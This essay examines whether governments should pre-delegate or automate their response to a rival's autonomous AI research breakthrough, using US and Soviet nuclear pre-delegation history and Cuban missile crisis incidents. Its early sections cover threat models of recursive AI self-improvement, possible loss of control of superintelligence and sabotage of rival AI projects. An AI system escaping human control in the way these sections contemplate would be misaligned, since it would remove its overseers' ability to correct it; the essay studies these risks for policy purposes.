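# Pre-delegation and automatic escalation triggers for responding to a rival AI breakthrough

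## What would it mean to decide the response to a rival's AI breakthrough in advance?

Pre-delegation and automatic escalation triggers let a government decide how it will respond to a crisis before one happens. Under pre-delegation, a leader authorizes a subordinate to decide whether to act when specified conditions arise. Under an automatic trigger, a specified event sets off a specified response with little or no further decision. Governments built such arrangements for nuclear weapons. Since 2025, strategists have argued over whether states should threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, which raises the question of how much of the response a state should fix in advance.

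Suppose an intelligence service tells its government, with moderate confidence, that a rival state's leading laboratory has begun fully autonomous AI research. Thousands of AI systems there now propose experiments, run them and train their successors, while the human researchers mostly watch. Officials must work out whether the report is right, how dangerous the research is, which responses are available, who may lawfully order them, what allies will accept, and how the rival will react. These questions normally go through several agencies and many meetings.

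The research in this example is an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. It worries strategists because it might lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons fast enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and that no rival could rely on its promises of peaceful use. They also think the state might lose control of the superintelligence, which would alarm its allies as well. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics they answer, doubt that one state could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could multiply a state's research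 effort so sharply that a gap of months would no longer be small.

### Five degrees of advance decision

Governments can prepare for the meeting in the example to very different extents. At one extreme, they have no plan, and officials start working out a response only when they receive the report. In September 1949, American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet atomic test, and the US government had not decided in advance how to respond. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb nearly five months later.

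A contingency plan saves some of that time because staff have already worked out the options and the forces each would need. American naval planners spent decades before 1941 revising War Plan Orange, their plan for a war with Japan, but the plan did not authorise anyone to start fighting.

Pre-delegation gives a subordinate advance authority to act under stated conditions. The subordinate still judges whether those conditions hold and whether acting is wise. President Eisenhower's instructions left these judgments to the commanders they allowed to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. In the AI case, the head of a cyber command might have permission to disrupt a rival's recursion once satisfied that one was under way.

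A law or declared policy can go further and require the response. In 1994 the US Congress required the president to impose sanctions on any non-nuclear-weapon state that detonated a nuclear device. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, the Clinton administration imposed the sanctions within days. Someone still had to determine that the tests had happened, but Congress had already decided that sanctions would follow.

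Finally, a machine can carry out the response. The Phalanx gun on many warships has an automatic mode that finds and fires on incoming missiles without a sailor's order. The crew's only decision is to switch that mode on beforehand.

The term "automatic trigger" covers both legally required responses and mechanical ones. The difference would matter a great deal in a crisis, because an official who is legally required to sign an order can still hesitate. A government could also set different rules for different responses, for example by requiring sanctions in law while leaving any attack to the head of government. Hendrycks and Khoja favour a looser approach than a strict trigger, with declared red lines, some deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks between rivals about what each would do.

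### Red lines, ladders and kinds of deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in early 2025. Under MAIM, rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The vocabulary comes mostly from older work on deterrence, and David Abecassis sets it out in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critical essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He describes deterrence as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive.

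A red line is an act or threshold that a state says it will answer with force, sabotage or other penalties. Abecassis gives the example of Taiwan, where the United States keeps its intentions vague but the implicit line is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island. The threatened consequences include military intervention and severe economic harm. Hendrycks and Khoja give another example of useful vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't specified how destructive it would have to be.

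AI researchers also use the phrase "red line", but for a limit on developers rather than a threat to a rival state. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recounts that in 2024 an international group of scientists suggested a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. A government could use the same wording in a threat, but the paper notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval are still unclear, and the threat would be unclear in the same way.

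An escalation ladder is a list of responses ordered from mild and covert to severe and open. The MAIM ladder, for instance, starts with covert sabotage and ends in broader hostilities. A government that decides its response in advance therefore has to choose how far up the ladder that decision extends. Authority to begin a quiet disruption is much more limited than authority to bomb a data centre.

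Threats also differ in how they are meant to deter. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the unwanted act fail, and Abecassis's example is arming an ally to resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as economic sanctions after an invasion that may well have succeeded. Sabotaging a rival's AI project is denial, while attacking its other assets would be punishment. Abecassis expects a MAIM threat to shift towards punishment because he doubts that sabotage alone could do more than delay a determined state.

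Preventive action responds to a danger expected later, whereas pre-emptive action responds to an attack believed to be imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But under the stricter definitions, sabotaging a recursion would usually be preventive. The rival in the opening example is doing research that might give it overwhelming power some months later, and the intelligence report contains no warning of an imminent attack.

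### The timing condition

The case for deciding early depends on a simple inequality. The decision window is the time between the first detectable sign of a breakthrough and the point after which a response no longer works. A response can succeed only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < decision window

Responding to a rival's breakthrough takes time to detect it, time to decide and time to act. Time to detect runs from the first available sign until the intelligence service recognises that sign and can make a case to its government. Time to act includes the wait for the response to take effect. Deciding in advance shortens only the time to decide.

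Suppose detecting a rival's breakthrough takes 40 days, an ordinary decision on how to respond takes 30, and acting on it takes another 30, for a total of 100 days. If pre-delegation cut the decision to 2 days, the total would fall to 72.

| Decision window | Ordinary decision (100 days) | Advance decision (72 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Too late | Too late |
| 90 days | Too late by 10 days | In time, with 18 days to spare |
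| 365 days | In time | In time |

Deciding in advance changes the outcome only when the window falls between the two totals, here 72 and 100 days. If the window is two weeks, even an instant decision comes too late, because detection and action alone take 70 days. A government that fears such a short window would do better to work on collecting intelligence and preparing its means of response, neither of which requires giving anyone new authority. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on rival AI work and preparing ways to disrupt it already fall within the normal work of intelligence and cyber agencies.

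The figures also suggest that mechanical triggers would add little, since replacing the pre-delegated official with a machine would save at most 2 more days out of 72. Minutes mattered in nuclear planning because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, and nobody has described an AI recursion that would finish that fast.

Officials would otherwise use some of the 28 days saved to question the report and catch a false alarm, meaning a report of a breakthrough that has not happened. A government could compensate by requiring stronger evidence before the rule applies, but it would then take longer to detect a breakthrough and be more likely to have a missed alarm, meaning a real breakthrough that goes unreported.

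### How long the window might be

Estimates of the window differ widely, and they don't all measure the same thing. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections give a recursion "months to years" to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. They contrast this with a scale of "days to weeks" that they attribute to Abecassis, but he gives no such figure in the MIRI essay. He argues there that a recursion could plausibly move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond, and that waiting for one leaves almost no margin for error in any case.

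The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is closer to the longer estimate. In a list of arguments about whether China could respond to an American lead, its *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that a takeoff over months to years would probably give Beijing time to notice and react. The exception is an unexpected jump, perhaps from a large algorithmic discovery, which IAPS thinks would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

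In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with actual events and found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the same transition would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to lengthen it further, before counting any speed-up from AI doing the research.

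The longer estimates rest on more detailed forecasting than the shorter one. But a recursion that lasts a year could leave a rival less than a year to respond. The developer may hide the early months, and it may be hard to tell when the recursion began. Abecassis notes that the help AI gives to researchers grows smoothly, so a developer can approach the threshold in small steps, none of which clearly crosses it. The window may also close before superintelligence arrives, if the developer has by then spread or protected its systems well enough that sabotage fails.

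The window for responding might also stay open longer. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argues that a state that built artificial general intelligence (AI at human level on a wide variety of tasks) would not automatically dominate its rivals. It would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power or influence, which could take time or fail. If that is right, rivals would still have a chance to respond after the first laboratory crosses a technical threshold.

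### The November 2026 forecasts

The strongest current reason for urgency is that forecasters now expect all this to begin sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published for the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers slow down substantially and deliberately. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, and it is close to what strategists describe as the start of a recursion. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

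Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, fitted to the new figure, gives a median of February 2027. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

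These forecasts are about when a window might open more than how long it would last. But if AI passes both milestones in 2027, as the group thinks quite possible, they will be less than a year apart. A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which the group also cites, puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can drive runaway progress. A government that wants an arrangement in place before it receives the first such report may therefore have only months to design one. Lifland and colleagues instead call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They also warn that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman researcher, so the breakthrough a government detects abroad might be a copy of its own.

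### What governments have adopted

No government appears to have publicly adopted pre-delegation or an automatic trigger against a rival's AI project. The evidence is best for the United States and much thinner for China, Britain, the European Union and NATO, and any of them could keep such instructions secret.

Washington's recent measures mostly concern American AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum meant to speed up military and intelligence use of AI and to guard American models and data centres against foreign adversaries (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). In October his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter and began 120 days of work, ending in mid-February 2027. At its first official meeting, the task force commissioned a study of AI risks and discussed no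 new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). One of its leaders is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and other failures. *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 3 December 2026) says the task force will reportedly also recommend how Washington should respond to AI incidents. But an incident at an American laboratory is a different problem from a breakthrough at a Chinese one, and nothing public indicates that the task force has taken up the problem of a Chinese breakthrough.

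In August 2026 CNAS, a prominent think tank, urged the United States to develop a technically sophisticated way to track performance thresholds in frontier AI, and to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence. Both would be early steps towards a contingency plan. The recommendations suggest that the United States had not yet taken these steps, at least as far as outsiders could see.

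## How did the United States and the Soviet Union delegate nuclear authority?

The fullest record of pre-delegation comes from American nuclear forces. According to *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, US law gives only the president the basic authority to order nuclear use, but the president may delegate it. From 1956 until at least 1968, presidents secretly gave senior officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. Almost nobody outside government knew about these arrangements until the early 1980s. The main documents came out between 1998 and 2012, and many passages are still secret. The Soviet record is much thinner. Historians know most about Cuba in 1962, and they disagree about what Moscow allowed its commander there to do.

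### From air defence to general war

President Eisenhower first delegated nuclear authority for air defence. In April 1956 he authorised the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States, its territories or its coastal approaches, and the armed forces had detailed procedures by December. Defenders would have little time to call the White House when a bomber approached, and they would be firing at a military target some distance from most civilians. Eisenhower considered advance authority for such cases "a very much less serious matter", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that obtained many of the relevant documents.

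On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation. According to James Lay's September 1958 analysis for the White House, *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, its new provisions let commanders use nuclear weapons against an attack from the sea, and to defend US forces abroad against the "Sino-Soviet bloc", meaning the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The authorisation also covered retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It did not take effect until the Defense Department had written implementing instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them, which took more than two years.

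A February 1957 draft, quoted by Wellerstein (2020) in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, gave two grounds for acting without the president. A commander might be "unable to obtain a decision by the President", or might judge that time and circumstances did not permit one. The second ground could apply even if the president was alive and reachable by telephone, rather than dead or cut off.

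### What the instructions allowed

Officials revised the general instructions between January 1959 and May 1960. Around December 1959, the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up separate orders for individual commanders. William Burr's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) is the clearest guide to the general instructions.

The United States delegated nuclear authority to a few very senior officers, called "Authorizing Commanders", including the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. According to a National Security Archive summary (2001), the secretary of defense could also order retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States if the president and his successors could not be reached.

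These officers could respond only to a major attack, not to "minor" incidents. The drafters' examples of a major attack included a submarine launching missiles at the United States and a large assault on an area that major US forces occupied. An attack on forces abroad counted only if it was evidently intended to make them militarily ineffective. The commander therefore had to judge an attack's scale and purpose, possibly while under fire.

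The Joint Chiefs' *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has printed with many deletions, also required that the commander act without the president only when the urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the President" or by someone empowered to act for him. This condition was stricter for some attacks than for others. The Joint Chiefs assumed that after a nuclear attack on the United States, the president would know about as much as the Pentagon did about who had attacked and how heavily. He would therefore order any retaliation himself unless communications had become impossible.

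The test was looser for an attack on forces overseas, where a commander could also act if waiting would mean a catastrophic defeat. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that the rules required commanders to "make every effort" to consult the president first, so far as this was consistent with preserving their command.

The authority was "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or his stand-in. The order to the Atlantic commander also required him to tell bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. Bombers could therefore still be recalled once contact was restored, but ballistic missiles already in flight could not.

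| Situation | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | What could the commander attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines about to attack the United States | No | The attacking aircraft or submarines |
| Major attack on major US forces abroad, nuclear or conventional | Yes, if the command could survive the delay | The attacking forces, but not on Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack |
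| Nuclear attack on the United States | Yes, and contact had to be impossible | The enemy responsible, including its territory |

For forces overseas, the drafters did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attack. In Burr's example, if Warsaw Pact armies had overrun US forces in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons. This was consistent with NATO planning in the 1950s, which assumed early nuclear use in a major war in central Europe, but it meant that a general could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. The ban on striking Soviet territory would have contained such a war only if Moscow had cooperated, and Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

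The order to the Atlantic commander, published by the Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, allowed him to "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" once he had established that communication was impossible. He had to prepare every possible means of communication in advance and try them all. Text has been deleted on both sides of this passage, so he may have had to meet other conditions. Even so, he could have mistaken a communications failure for an attack on Washington. Eisenhower had wanted more certainty. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) quotes him as insisting that the commander "knew in fact" that a nuclear attack had occurred.

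### How Eisenhower tightened the wording

Eisenhower followed the drafting closely. At a meeting on 27 June 1958, he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was more worried about allies. He thought the instructions, meant to help the United States act quickly, were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict American use of nuclear weapons or even expel US forces. The State Department also saw a great political advantage in the president keeping control of nuclear weapons, though Dulles did not press this point.

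After the meeting, Eisenhower ruled that commanders defending forces abroad must not violate agreements with host countries. The State Department would meanwhile seek changes to any agreement that prevented US forces from defending themselves. To reduce the risk of leaks, Eisenhower limited the instructions to six or seven commanders, each of whom would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Only three copies of the amended draft would exist, and each commander would receive his own orders under seal.

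This secrecy worked for more than twenty years, but it also kept the rules from people who might have found faults in them. Even people who wrote top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear command could not freely discuss pre-delegation.

The August 1958 draft defined an attack as "a major hostile assault", yet one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major US port underwater. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Sino-Soviet bloc. In his analysis, Lay asked whether it might instead come from a Middle Eastern country. Commanders could use nuclear weapons against all parts of the attacking force, including those inside bloc territory. Lay pointed out that, with long-range weapons, this kind of defence might be equivalent to retaliation.

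Officials brought Eisenhower a revised text on 19 December 1958. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* shows that he still had doubts. Gordon Gray, his national security adviser, told him that the earlier language had been too broad. Commanders could now pursue attackers into other territory, but not into the Soviet Union unless the United States had been attacked. Eisenhower asked whether the rules applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gray answered that they covered any attack that threatened to destroy US forces overseas.

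Eisenhower then asked whether a commander would destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He also recalled the 1937 sinking of the *Panay*, an American gunboat, by Japanese aircraft as the kind of limited incident he did not want a commander to treat as a major attack on the fleet. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, assured him that the text set out only principles and that each commander's own orders would cover such cases. Eisenhower kept the text for further study.

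Eisenhower was also determined to keep the authority from spreading down the chain of command. The 1957 authorisation had allowed delegation down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. By December 1958 he wanted no one to delegate to an officer at that level, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Germany, without his specific approval. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, Quarles's successor, that the wording must avoid "giving license" to commanders. He asked to approve any supplementary guidance himself, and told Gates to meet the commanders in person so that they would all understand the instructions the same way.

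The editing seems to have helped. In Burr's summary of the later text, the submarine is launching missiles, which is much clearer evidence of an attack than entering a harbour. But nobody outside government can check how the commanders' orders covered the torpedoed carrier, because whole pages are still missing. Eisenhower also relied on his officers' discipline and on his belief that Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves.

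### Kennedy, Johnson and "Furtherance"

Ten days after President Kennedy took office in January 1961, Bundy warned him about these "decisions-in-advance". He wrote that a subordinate commander facing substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you".

The documents mostly support Bundy. A commander overseas could use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack without a presidential order. He had no authority to strike the Soviet Union unless the United States was also under attack, so a holocaust would have required either a Soviet reply, which was quite possible, or a breach of the rules. Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis.

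Kennedy did tighten control in one place, Turkey, during the Cuban crisis. According to History News Network, he ordered American crews there not to fire their Jupiter missiles at the Soviet Union without his personal authorisation, even if attacked. When an official told him that such instructions had already gone out, he asked for them to be reinforced.

Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, had turned against pre-delegation by January 1963. He said that month that a commander might confuse an accidental nuclear explosion with an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide to launch. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated set of instructions. The documents released so far do not explain why.

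Johnson approved the pre-delegation instructions, code-named "Furtherance", on 26 March, understanding them to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. According to the National Security Archive (2018), commanders could retaliate after a surprise attack if nuclear detonations on US territory were confirmed and nobody could reach the president or his successors. They could then attack the entire Sino-Soviet bloc. General Andrew Goodpaster, director of the Joint Staff, said this meant every country in the bloc except Yugoslavia.

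By 1964 the Soviet Union and China had fallen out, and the main US war plan already allowed for holding back strikes on China. Commanders acting under Furtherance in the president's absence did not have that option until 1968, so they could have been authorised to destroy a country that had taken no part in the attack.

It was also unclear whom they had to try to reach first. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) examines a military aide's notes from Johnson's briefing that March. If the president and vice president were both unavailable, power was to pass to McNamara. But the vice presidency was vacant, and the Speaker of the House was next in the legal line of succession.

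On 14 October 1968 Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, recommended three changes to the commanders' orders. The existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968). First, Clifford wanted commanders to be able to respond against only one of the two countries, and to respond in a limited way to a small or accidental attack. Second, he wanted them to respond to a conventional attack with conventional forces. Third, he wanted to give them a second document, which Burr identifies as a summary of US agreements with foreign governments on nuclear weapons, the subject that had worried Dulles ten years earlier. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the changes essential and said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved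 the changes the next day.

Burr describes the old plan as a nearly automatic strike on both countries, even after a conventional or accidental attack. Clifford's remarks support that reading, but they are hard to reconcile with the other documents. The 1959 order to Strategic Air Command directed retaliation at "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack", and the Archive's later account of Furtherance lists confirmed nuclear detonations as a condition. Clifford may have been describing the war plans that commanders would have had to use, or the 1964 revision may have changed more than Johnson realised. The public copy of the 1964 instructions has too many deletions to settle the matter.

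If Furtherance required commanders to launch a full strike on both the Soviet Union and China once its conditions were met, it was closer to an automatic trigger than to pre-delegation.

Studies by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, indicate that American pre-delegation continued at least through the late 1980s. It is not publicly known whether any of it survives.

### The Soviet commander in Cuba

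In the autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union sent Cuba 98 tactical nuclear warheads for short-range missiles and aircraft, and other warheads for longer-range missiles that could reach the United States. The force's commander, General Issa Pliyev, received written orders dated 8 September. These orders, *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962), left the decision to enter combat to the Soviet government. The longer-range missiles were to fire only on a signal from Moscow, though Pliyev could order the air defences into action himself.

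The defence ministry prepared another order, with the same date, that would have let Pliyev use the tactical weapons against a US attack if he could not contact Moscow, a condition much like the American one. Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky never signed it. According to the National Security Archive (2013), this was probably because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not approved it.

On 22 October, the day Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles, Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion but to leave out the missile forces and all nuclear warheads. Four days later Pliyev reported that he had decided to move warheads closer to their missiles. He asked Moscow to approve this and to let him prepare tactical missiles for launch if the Americans invaded. Moscow refused both requests. On 27 October Malinovsky (1962) wrote in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense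 Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow, a ban that specifically covered the tactical weapons.

Historians disagree about whether Soviet commanders in Cuba ever had authority to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's approval. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given commanders this authority orally before they left for Cuba, and other Soviet veterans agreed. The National Security Archive treats the 27 October telegram as indirect support, since Moscow was evidently worried that officers might use the weapons on their own. Kramer (1995) argues in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that Pliyev never had this authority during the crisis.

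The written evidence favours Kramer. The only document granting the authority is unsigned, and Pliyev would hardly have asked for permission on 26 October if he thought he already had it. The word "confirm" in the telegram also suggests that Moscow was repeating an existing ban. But Moscow could still have granted the authority orally and then cancelled it with the order of 22 October.

In an invasion, the officers' beliefs about their authority might have mattered more than what Malinovsky had signed. No technical lock stopped them from firing the tactical weapons, although Kramer notes that Pliyev would have needed cooperation all along the chain of command. The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet troops would very likely have used the weapons in their first salvo against an American landing.

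Kramer argues that the Cuban missile crisis strengthened Moscow's determination to keep nuclear decisions to itself. By the late 1960s, its Warsaw Pact allies had no say in the use of nuclear weapons on their territory. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership.

### What delegation was for, and what applies to AI

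The United States pre-delegated nuclear authority so that officers could retaliate even if an attack killed or isolated the president, and could respond to attacks moving too fast for a presidential decision.

The first purpose has little bearing on a rival's AI breakthrough. The head of government would still be alive and reachable when news arrived that a foreign laboratory had begun an intelligence recursion, so the condition for retaliation in Eisenhower's instructions would not be met. A subordinate would also have no better information than the leader. The Joint Chiefs assumed that the president would know about as much as the Pentagon even during a nuclear attack, and a leader should be at least as well informed when the evidence is an intelligence report that officials have days to discuss.

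Speed still matters, but much less than it did for air defence, since a recursion would probably take months rather than minutes. If a government adopted his test, that urgency must clearly rule out a decision by the leader, the head of a cyber command could almost never act alone. An ordinary decision would take time mostly because of debate, and very little of that time would be spent reaching the leader. A contingency plan could shorten the debate and still leave the final decision to the head of government. Delegating that decision as well might save only a few more hours or days.

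Those hours could matter if a chance to disrupt the rival's work were about to disappear. The closest precedent would be air defence, where Eisenhower allowed the most freedom because the targets were military and civilians were relatively distant. A government could similarly delegate mild, reversible disruption and reserve anything harsher for its leader. But Eisenhower's air-defence forces would have been responding to an attack on their country, and his commanders could not strike Soviet territory unless the United States was under attack. A laboratory training an AI system in its own country has not attacked anyone. The released instructions therefore offer no precedent for letting a subordinate start hostilities against a foreign AI project.

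The conditions for delegated action would also be harder to write for an AI breakthrough. Lay found serious ambiguities even in rules about submarines and bombers, which are physical objects that people can detect. A commander responding to recursive self-improvement would have to judge how much of a foreign laboratory's research still depended on humans, probably from partial and secret evidence.

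Some of Eisenhower's safeguards would still be useful, especially personally briefing the people who hold the authority and having their authority lapse once the leader can decide. An AI arrangement would also need much more frequent review, because forecasts about AI can change within months. Furtherance treated the Soviet Union and China as a single enemy for four years after the main war plan stopped doing so.

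## How much accident risk did nuclear delegation create?

No officer with delegated nuclear authority is publicly known to have misused it. But that record covers only a few decades, and on one day in October 1962 a few junior officers had the means to start a nuclear exchange while their leaders knew little about what the officers were doing.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. He told the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) that nuclear forces must always be able to strike on a valid order, even after a devastating attack. Otherwise a rival would have a strong reason to attack first. But the weapons must also never go off by accident or without a valid order. Measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. Pre-delegation, one of Feaver's examples, makes it harder for an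 enemy to win by killing the president, but it also makes unauthorised or confused use more likely. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), add a third aim of keeping nuclear weapons under much tighter civilian control than ordinary ones.

The "never" side can fail in several ways. Accidental use is a detonation nobody intended, such as one caused by a bomber crash. Unauthorised use occurs when someone deliberately fires a weapon without the authority to do so. Mistaken but authorised use occurs when someone with that authority fires because he wrongly believes its conditions have been met.

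Pre-delegation has little direct effect on accidental use, since a bomb dropped by accident behaves the same way whoever had the authority to use it. It mainly raises the risk of mistaken but authorised use, because more people can make the mistake. This error is also the hardest to catch, since everyone further down the chain of command is obeying an apparently valid order. Burr traces Eisenhower's edits to a concern that commanders might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

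### The U-2 over Siberia

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect fallout from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating properly by the stars. At about noon Washington time, he crossed into Soviet airspace, more than a thousand miles off course.

Dobbs (2008), a *Washington Post* reporter, reconstructed the flight and found that at least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot Maultsby down but could climb only to within about 10,000 feet of him. Strategic Air Command then asked for American fighters to protect him, and two F-102 interceptors took off from western Alaska. Earlier that week, technicians had replaced the interceptors' conventional weapons with nuclear air-to-air missiles, the standard procedure on heightened alert. Each F-102 had one pilot,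 who could fire by pushing a few buttons. The interceptors found Maultsby gliding home with his engine off, and nobody fired.

Official records document much of this story. Charts published by the National Security Archive (2008) show Maultsby's route and the Soviet pursuit, and a Pentagon report from that afternoon notes that both sides had sent up fighters. Other records show that Defense Secretary McNamara learned of the missing plane at 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it entered Soviet airspace.

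Accounts of what the pilots were thinking come from later recollection. Leon Schmutz, who was 26 and not long out of flight school, recalled wondering what he would do if he met Soviet fighters, since his only defence was a nuclear warhead. Memories of that day can be unreliable. An Air Force general said in 1975 that McNamara had run from a meeting shouting that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the hotline did not exist until after the crisis.

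Dobbs writes that, in theory, pilots needed the president's authority to use these missiles. But if Eisenhower's 1956 air-defence authority still applied, an American officer might have mistaken Soviet fighters chasing a U-2 towards Alaska for the attacking aircraft it covered. He could then have started a nuclear exchange while believing that he was following the rules.

### The submarine B-59

That evening American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface in the western Atlantic. The destroyers' logs record the pursuit and the practice depth charges the ships dropped to signal the submarine to surface. A Soviet planning document from September 1962 assigned one nuclear torpedo to each submarine bound for Cuba. The Americans did not know about these torpedoes.

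No contemporary document released so far mentions an order to prepare B-59's nuclear torpedo. Soviet submariners first described the order more than thirty years later. The best-known account is in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, remembered men fainting in the heat and foul air as explosions shook the hull. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. Orlov said Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready, shouting that war might already have begun. By Orlov's account, Savitsky then consulted two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

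In other accounts, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine surfaced, when an American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights on and guns firing. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine, gave this version to a historian in 2012, according to the National Security Archive (2022). Peace News, drawing on a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports the memories of Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59. Arkhipov's only known public account is a 1997 talk, published in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*.

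| Witness | Where he was | What he later described |
|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Inside B-59 | An order to ready the torpedo while submerged, which Savitsky then dropped |
| Leonenko | Inside B-59 | One order while submerged and another after surfacing, which Arkhipov stopped |
| Ketov | On another submarine | An order after surfacing that never reached the torpedo officer |
| Arkhipov | On B-59's conning tower | Blinding lights and gunfire, but no nuclear order and no role of his own |

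Arkhipov did say that a captain might have dived by instinct, after which nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had fired at the submarine or only near it. The National Security Archive takes this as implicit confirmation of the story. But in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), the historian Sergey Radchenko calls the evidence oral history and "not particularly convincing". He notes that Russian files released in 2022 contained nothing about the incident, but that this proves nothing either way.

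Savitsky probably ordered the torpedo readied, since two men aboard remembered the order. How close he came to firing is much less certain, and so is the popular claim that Arkhipov alone prevented a nuclear war.

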